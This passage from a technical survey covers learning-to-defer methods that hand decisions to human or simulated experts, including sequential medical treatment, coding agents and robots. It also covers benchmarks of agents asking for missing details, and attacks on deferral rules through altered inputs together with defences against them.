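1. The developer collects past records of patients' states, treatments and outcomes from the place where the system will work.
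2. For each time step, the developer fits a separate model of how treatment changes a patient's state, so that the same treatment can have different effects early and late. The developer then draws many versions of these models that are all plausible given the records.
3. Starting from the last time step and working backwards, SLTD calculates V_keep and V_defer under each version.
4. It defers if the share of versions in which deferring wins by more than c exceeds τ.

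For example, if deferring is better in 70 of 100 versions, the system defers at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The versions differ most for states with few records, so a low threshold makes the system more likely to defer in those states.

### What the treatment experiments found

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on an artificial task, a diabetes simulator and HIV records. In the 15-step artificial task, the system's policy makes bad choices in states where rewards are still good, and the harm appears only later. The better of the two actions also changes partway through. The simulator covers 24 hours of insulin treatment in adolescents, during which each patient's responses gradually change into those of a different patient. The HIV records cover 32,960 people over an average of 14 years and are used in two cases. In both, the system follows one drug treatment, and deferring means switching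 to another, which is recommended by treatment guidelines in the first case and by clinical collaborators in the second.

The table gives the average total reward, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets. The single-case method is a version of Madras and colleagues' method that uses the same fixed treatment policy.

| Method | Artificial task | Diabetes simulator | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
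|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | −1.80 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Single-case deferral | 5.73 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| SLTD, immediate reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| SLTD, unchanging responses | 5.59 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
| Full SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

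Full SLTD had the highest reward in all four tests. In the first HIV case, its lead over the expert was within the margin of error, so its benefit was needing the expert for only a third of decisions. Single-case deferral did worse in that case than either party alone, perhaps because alternating between two treatment plans can be worse than following either.

Looking ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a dose appear quickly. Allowing for changing responses also leaves less data for each model, because each time step gets its own. In an earlier version of the paper, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), Joshi and colleagues used an artificial task with milder changes, and the method that assumed unchanging responses did slightly better (5.94 against 5.85). They also found that handing over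 later than SLTD recommended made the total reward more variable, except when SLTD's own first deferral came late.

Accounting for uncertainty about the models mattered most with real records. When SLTD drew only one version of the models, ignoring uncertainty about how patients respond, its reward fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first HIV case and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the second. The results for the artificial task and the simulator hardly changed.

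No doctor took over from the system in any of these tests. The diabetes "expert" was another computer policy, learned under the changed conditions, and the HIV results are estimates from past records. The developer also fits SLTD to records that already contain the change it must handle. The experiments therefore support planning deferrals around a known pattern of change, such as growing drug resistance, but they don't show how well SLTD would work under a change missing from the records.

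### How an agent's history moves away from the expert's

A language-model agent fixing a software bug reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. Its input at each turn includes everything it has written and seen so far, so an odd choice at turn 5 is still in the input at turn 40. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect in two student models that other researchers had trained to imitate a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

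They picked ten bug-fixing problems at random and collected 50 runs per model. They used a neural network to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers, then calculated the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Different samples of the expert's runs stayed close together, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the gap.

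A large distance doesn't prove that the student is failing, because the student may have found another route to the same fix. But if the developer sets a novelty test's threshold using the expert's histories, the test may flag most of the student's later turns, including many that need no help. The developer should set the threshold on the student's own runs, separately for early and late turns, and check how often flagged runs fail.

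Lauffer and colleagues then used the expert to produce better training data. The student started each problem, and the expert took over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finished it. The researchers kept only the runs that passed all the software tests and trained the student on the expert's part of each. The student thus learned what an expert does in situations the student creates.

Before training, the larger student solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, and training instead on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0%. The three-point difference is about 15 problems out of 500, so chance may account for part of it. When training also included the student's part of the corrected runs, the score was 31.8%, and nearly all the benefit was gone.

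This is imitation learning, not a test of deferral, because the expert takes over at random rather than when a rule calls for help, and the trained student works alone. The runs still suggest that an expert can rescue some tasks midway. On one set of training problems, 62.3% of the runs with a takeover succeeded, compared with 36% of the student's own runs on problems from the same collection. But there is no matching figure for the expert working from the start, so the effect of taking over late is unknown.

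A developer could use random takeovers to build a deferral rule. If the expert takes over at turn 5 in some runs and turn 25 in others, the developer can compare success rates to see how much an earlier hand-over helps. SLTD makes the same comparison using its models. Random takeovers are practical when the expert is another model. With human experts, the developer would probably have to limit them to simulated tasks or old cases.

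### A robot that acts, asks or learns

Handing over the whole task isn't always the best way to use a person. If a robot doesn't know which of two bins to put a cup in, a one-line answer is enough. If it can't grasp the cup, an answer won't help, and someone has to guide the arm. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy separate these situations with uncertainty-aware policy steering, which works as follows:

1. The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements. A learned model predicts how each would turn out, and a vision-language model describes the results in words.
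2. The vision-language model estimates how likely each result is to be what the user wants. "None of the above" is also an option.
3. Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a list of plausible options.
4. If the list contains one sequence, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements and later trains on the correction.

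The robot makes this choice two or three times per task, and the choices depend on each other. Calibrating each one separately could give a misleading guarantee. With 85% reliability per choice, three independent choices would all be right only 61% of the time. Yuan and colleagues instead score each calibration task by the lowest probability that the model gave to any acceptable option. The 85% guarantee then covers all the choices in a task together.

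In the cup task, the robot succeeded on 65% of ambiguous instructions when it could ask questions. It succeeded on 50% with a similar system that never asked, and on 80% after training on corrections. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 65% and 50% is three trials. People had to intervene in 6% of steps, counting a question as one step. The rate was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control policy disagreed.

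These tests did not include a shift, because the test instructions and scenes came from the same source as the 80 calibration tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted results and their descriptions are correct. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot might wrongly predict that a movement will succeed and carry it out without asking for help. Training on corrections can also break the calibration because it changes the movements the robot generates, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each update.

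### Testing whether agents know when to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether language-model agents ask for information they need. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, a language model that supplied a detail when asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

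| Model | Database, all details given | Database, agent must ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Part of the drop occurs because an agent has to obtain every missing detail to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of these details in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent that needed four independent details would obtain all of them in about 14% of attempts. All four models now have successors, so the scores may be out of date.

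The agents also had to start work before they could see what was missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and could not look at the database, it obtained just 11% of the missing details. A system that decides just once, at the start of a task, whether to ask would therefore miss most of the reasons for asking. Trinh and colleagues also found that rewarding a smaller model for well-aimed questions led it to ask better ones and solve more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

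However, HiL-Bench uses tasks that the agents could do if no information were missing. The simulated person is always right and gives the same answer no matter when the agent asks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to deferral under shift. Its agents master one set of tasks without help, then face unfamiliar ones in which they can hand control to a simulated expert at any step and take it back later. Each step under the expert's control incurs a fixed penalty. The paper compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a deferral rule trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present.

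An agent that hands over control needs a separate rule for taking it back. If it uses a 10% estimated chance of error as the threshold for both, control will pass back and forth when the estimate fluctuates between 9% and 11%. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), which describes a robot system with several controllers, uses different conditions for handing over and taking back control, an idea from an earlier method called LazyDAgger. For example, an agent might hand over at 10% and take control back only below 3%.

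Danesh and colleagues also offer a way to choose a deferral rule before the agent faces unfamiliar tasks. The developer trains a weaker copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, then tests candidate rules on the full set, with the weak copy as the agent and the fully trained agent as the expert. The developer picks the rule that does best. To make the copy realistically weak, the developer needs an estimate of how badly the real agent will do on the new tasks. The method was effective at choosing among candidate rules, but Danesh and colleagues conclude that the candidates were too simple to close the gap.

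## Protecting the deferral decision against manipulated inputs

Some people have a reason to change inputs to influence the deferral decision, whereas a new camera changes photographs without regard to the deferral rule. A fraudster wants a purchase to go through without an analyst seeing it, and an expert who is paid per case gains from receiving more cases. A natural corruption test might show that a certain amount of blur misroutes 2% of lesions, but someone who knows the rule could misroute far more by choosing a different change of the same size for each image.

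### How routing can change while the diagnosis stays the same

Suppose the classifier labels a group B lesion a mole with a confidence of 0.70, and the deferral rule estimates that the dermatologist has a 0.72 chance of being right, so the system defers. A slight change to the photograph lowers the dermatologist's estimated chance to 0.69, and the system uses the classifier's label instead. The label and its confidence have not changed, so an ordinary robustness test, which counts changed labels, records no failure.

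If this happened to all of group B, system accuracy would fall from 0.93 to 0.90, although none of the classifier's answers had changed. If the changes sent group A to the dermatologist instead, there would be 1,000 lesions a day for 200 places. Ordinary tests also count changed labels on deferred cases, where they do no harm because the expert answers. A developer therefore has to run the whole system on altered inputs and record who decides each case.

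### How much harm manipulation can do

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, measured the harm on CIFAR-100. Their rule chose among a fixed classifier, which was right on 61.0% of images, and three simulated experts, who were right on 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8%. An automated search altered each image, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Only the rule received the altered image, so the classifier's and experts' answers stayed the same and any lost accuracy came from routing. The table gives the system accuracy the preprint reports for an ordinary rule and a defended one.

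| Aim of the change | Ordinary rule | Defended rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Send each image to a party likely to get it wrong | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Make the system keep every image | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Send every image to the 53.9% expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send every image to the 45.1% expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send every image to the 5.8% expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

With the ordinary rule, system accuracy fell almost exactly to the chosen party's in three of the four targeted tests, which suggests that nearly every image was sent to that party. When an attack forced the system to keep images instead of deferring them, the system lost all the accuracy it had gained from its experts. The attack with no fixed destination was the most harmful because it could send each image to a party that was wrong about it.

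These attacks assume an attacker who knows the rule, the correct label and every party's answer. One who knew less would probably do less damage. But an automated search can miss the worst change, so a more thorough attack might lower the defended figures further.

Montreuil also lists overloading the experts and inflating costs among an attacker's possible aims. The experiments measured accuracy but not workload, so they don't show how easily an attacker could overload the experts.

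### A loss that penalises unstable routing

The defence, called SARD, leaves the classifier and the experts alone and retrains only the rule. With one expert and no consultation fee, it works as follows. Let s be the rule's score for deferring minus its score for keeping, so that the system defers when s is positive. Let D be the largest change in s that any permitted change to the input can cause. Apart from a standard penalty on large network weights, the loss on a training case is

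1{m ≠ y} · [log(1 + e^(s/ρ)) + νD] + 1{h(x) ≠ y} · [log(1 + e^(−s/ρ)) + νD]

The first bracket pushes s down, towards keeping the case, when only the expert was wrong, and the second pushes s up, towards deferring, when only the classifier was wrong. The developer chooses ρ, which sets how large a lead the loss requires, and ν, which sets the weight of the smoothness term D. With several experts, each party's bracket is weighted by the total cost of all the other parties' answers, and D covers the differences between all the scores.

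Suppose only the dermatologist diagnoses a lesion correctly. One rule gives deferral a lead of 2, but a permitted change can move that lead by 3, so the system might diagnose the lesion itself. A second rule gives deferral a lead of only 0.8, but permitted changes can move it by at most 0.5, so the system always defers. With ρ = 1 and no smoothness term, the first rule has the lower loss, at 0.13 against 0.37. With ν = 0.2, the losses are 0.73 and 0.47, so training favours the second rule.

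Requiring the deferral rule to change slowly as the photograph changes also reduces the margin by which the chosen party outscores the others, because the rule is less able to separate lesions that look alike but should go to different parties.

### What the guarantee says

The consistency result is a bound on how far the system falls short of the best one possible under attack. If the classifier and the rule could be any function, it reads

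shortfall under attack ≤ classifier's shortfall + 0.69 · (rule's shortfall on the robust surrogate)

Each shortfall is the gap between the loss achieved and the lowest possible loss. The figure 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. As the rule's surrogate shortfall shrinks to zero, its routing approaches the best possible routing under input changes of the permitted size. The proof also requires that, for every input, the family of rules includes one whose scores stay at least ρ apart and in the same order under all permitted changes.

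The surrogate in this bound is hard to minimise, so developers train on the smooth loss above. The guarantee for that loss is weaker because it compares the smooth loss with the lowest value of the harder surrogate, which training on the smooth loss may never reach. The preprint's proof that the smooth loss lies above the harder one also requires ν to be at least 1/ρ, but the experiments used ρ = 1 and set ν to 0.01 or 0.05. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the accuracies measured with the defence.

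The bound compares the rule with the best possible one, so even where it holds, it does not certify the routing of any particular lesion. If two lesions should go to different parties but differ by less than the permitted change, no rule can protect both. The defended system scored 49.8% under the most harmful attack, 11 points less than the classifier would have scored by answering every case. Switching off deferral would still not be safe, because a real classifier would also read the altered image.

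The size limit excludes most of the changes in the earlier sections:

- A new kind of lesion doesn't lie within eight colour levels of a familiar one, and a new camera could shift every colour by 20.
- The loss takes the experts' answers from the training data. If the dermatologist's accuracy on group B falls to 0.60, a defended rule will keep deferring group B, and small changes to the photographs will not dislodge it from that mistake.
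- A fraudster can replace a delivery address entirely but cannot alter the age of a bank account. A limit on the size of a change describes neither fact, so a bank would have to define the permitted changes field by field.

### When the classifier and the rule share a network

In a two-stage system, the developer can protect the classifier separately from the deferral decision. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies joint training for classification, where one network scores every label and every expert. A single altered image can then change the diagnosis, the routing or both, and an attacker can target a particular diagnosis as well as a particular expert.

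Their loss adds up the penalties for every label and every expert that some permitted change could make the system choose. This is pessimistic, because an attacker can submit only one version of an image. If different changes could produce three different wrong labels, the loss counts three errors where only one can occur. The consistency proof applies to this total, which is an upper bound on the harm from a single change, so the rule that minimises the total may not minimise the actual harm.

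Training also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate search for each possible outcome. With ten labels, three experts and ten search steps per outcome, each pass through the training data takes 1 + 13 × 10 = 131 times as much computation as usual.

The table compares the joint defence with the two-stage one. The attacks here have no fixed target and aim to do as much harm as possible. DermaMNIST is a collection of small skin-lesion images covering seven diagnoses.

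| Test | Ordinary, unaltered | Defended, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Defended, attacked | Share of altered inputs above which the defence pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two-stage | 72.8% | 67.0% | 17.2% | 49.8% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 82.7% | 75.6% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 22% |
| DermaMNIST, joint | 83.4% | 81.8% | 30.8% | 71.1% | 4% |

When the attack tried to steer the joint systems toward a randomly chosen label or expert, the defence raised accuracy from 19.8% to 68.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.1% to 80.7% on DermaMNIST. The DermaMNIST skin-lesion test is closest to the clinic's situation, but it used simulated experts, who were each right 85% of the time on three diagnoses and guessed on the other four. The two-stage and joint experiments used different networks, images and experts, so we can't tell from the table which kind of training is safer.

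### The price in accuracy and in experts' time

The last column of the table is calculated from the other four. If a share p of CIFAR-100 images is altered, the ordinary rule scores 72.8 − 55.6p and the defended one 67.0 − 17.2p. The two scores are equal at p = 0.15, and above that the defended rule does better. If nobody alters the images, the defence lowers accuracy by 5.8 points, about half of what deferral had added to the classifier's accuracy. A clinic that takes its own photographs would probably lose accuracy for protection it rarely needs. The calculation counts all errors equally. In fraud detection, the altered cases are mostly frauds, and a missed fraud costs more than a wrongly rejected customer, so the defence is worth using at a lower share of altered cases.

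Defending against attacks worsens performance on unaltered data by an amount that varies by task. In Montreuil and colleagues' object-detection test, the defended system scored 43.9 on unaltered images, against 44.4 for the ordinary one. Under attack it scored between 39.0 and 39.7, close to the main model's own 39.5, which would be expected if it kept nearly every image instead of deferring. On a dataset of crime rates, the joint defence raised the average error on unaltered records by 21%.

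Developers can also protect a system by deferring more. *ATRO* (2020) argues for abstaining by citing a proof that harmful small changes to inputs exist for any classifier. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, describe a simple version in which the system abstains on every input within a fixed distance of the classifier's decision boundary. Increasing this distance catches more altered inputs but also more genuine ones, and *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that this trade-off remains however the developer draws the abstention region.

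Many of these studies understate the drawbacks of the defence because, as *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out, they treat rejecting an altered input as a correct decision with no penalty. On an ordinary day, the clinic keeps 855 lesions and has room for 55 more deferrals. If a protective band caught 8% of the kept lesions, it would add 68 deferrals, more than the dermatologists could take, even if nobody had altered an input. The 2023 paper instead sets a larger penalty for rejecting slightly altered inputs than for rejecting heavily altered ones, since a good classifier should still get the slightly altered ones right.

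A novelty test adds only limited protection. A barely visible change to an image of a familiar lesion leaves it close to the training data, so the density ratio may hardly move. Small changes can also distort the network-computed features the test relies on, just as they distort the rule's scores. The test is more useful against changes too large for the robust loss to cover, such as heavy edits to a photograph. But each flagged case takes up one of the dermatologists' places, so someone could overload them by triggering flags on purpose. Both robustness papers compare their defended rules only with undefended ones, so it is unknown how much a novelty test would add to a robust loss.

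### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

A clinic can send some types of cases to a person regardless of any score. The type should depend on information that the sender of the image cannot change, such as an earlier melanoma in the clinic's own records. A merchant that reviews every purchase above a certain amount should apply that limit to each card's weekly total, because a fraudster could otherwise split one large purchase into several small ones.

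Deferring fixed categories uses capacity every day. If 5% of the clinic's patients have had a melanoma, the policy covers 50 lesions a day. The rule would already defer about seven of these if they were typical, so daily deferrals rise from 145 to about 188, out of a capacity of 200. If the other 43 all belonged to group A, the dermatologist alone would make about two more errors on them than the classifier would, so both should answer, as in an audit.

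Random review of kept cases works against manipulation only if nobody can influence the draw. The clinic should make the draw after the photograph arrives, using a random number unrelated to the image or its scores. Because an attacker can try to keep novelty scores low, a clinic that targets its reviews at high scores should still pick part of the sample at random, regardless of score.

If the clinic reviews 20 of its 855 kept lesions, each has a 2.3% chance of being selected. A single altered photograph will usually escape review, but someone who alters 100 has only about a 9% chance that none will be reviewed. Staff can take a fresh photograph of each selected lesion and run the system again. If the system often routes the two photographs differently, either someone is altering the images or the rule is too sensitive to small changes.

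An expert who is paid per case has an incentive to manipulate inputs so that the rule sends them more cases. The clinic can remove this incentive by letting the rule decide only whether to defer, then choosing at random among the dermatologists who are about equally good at that kind of lesion.
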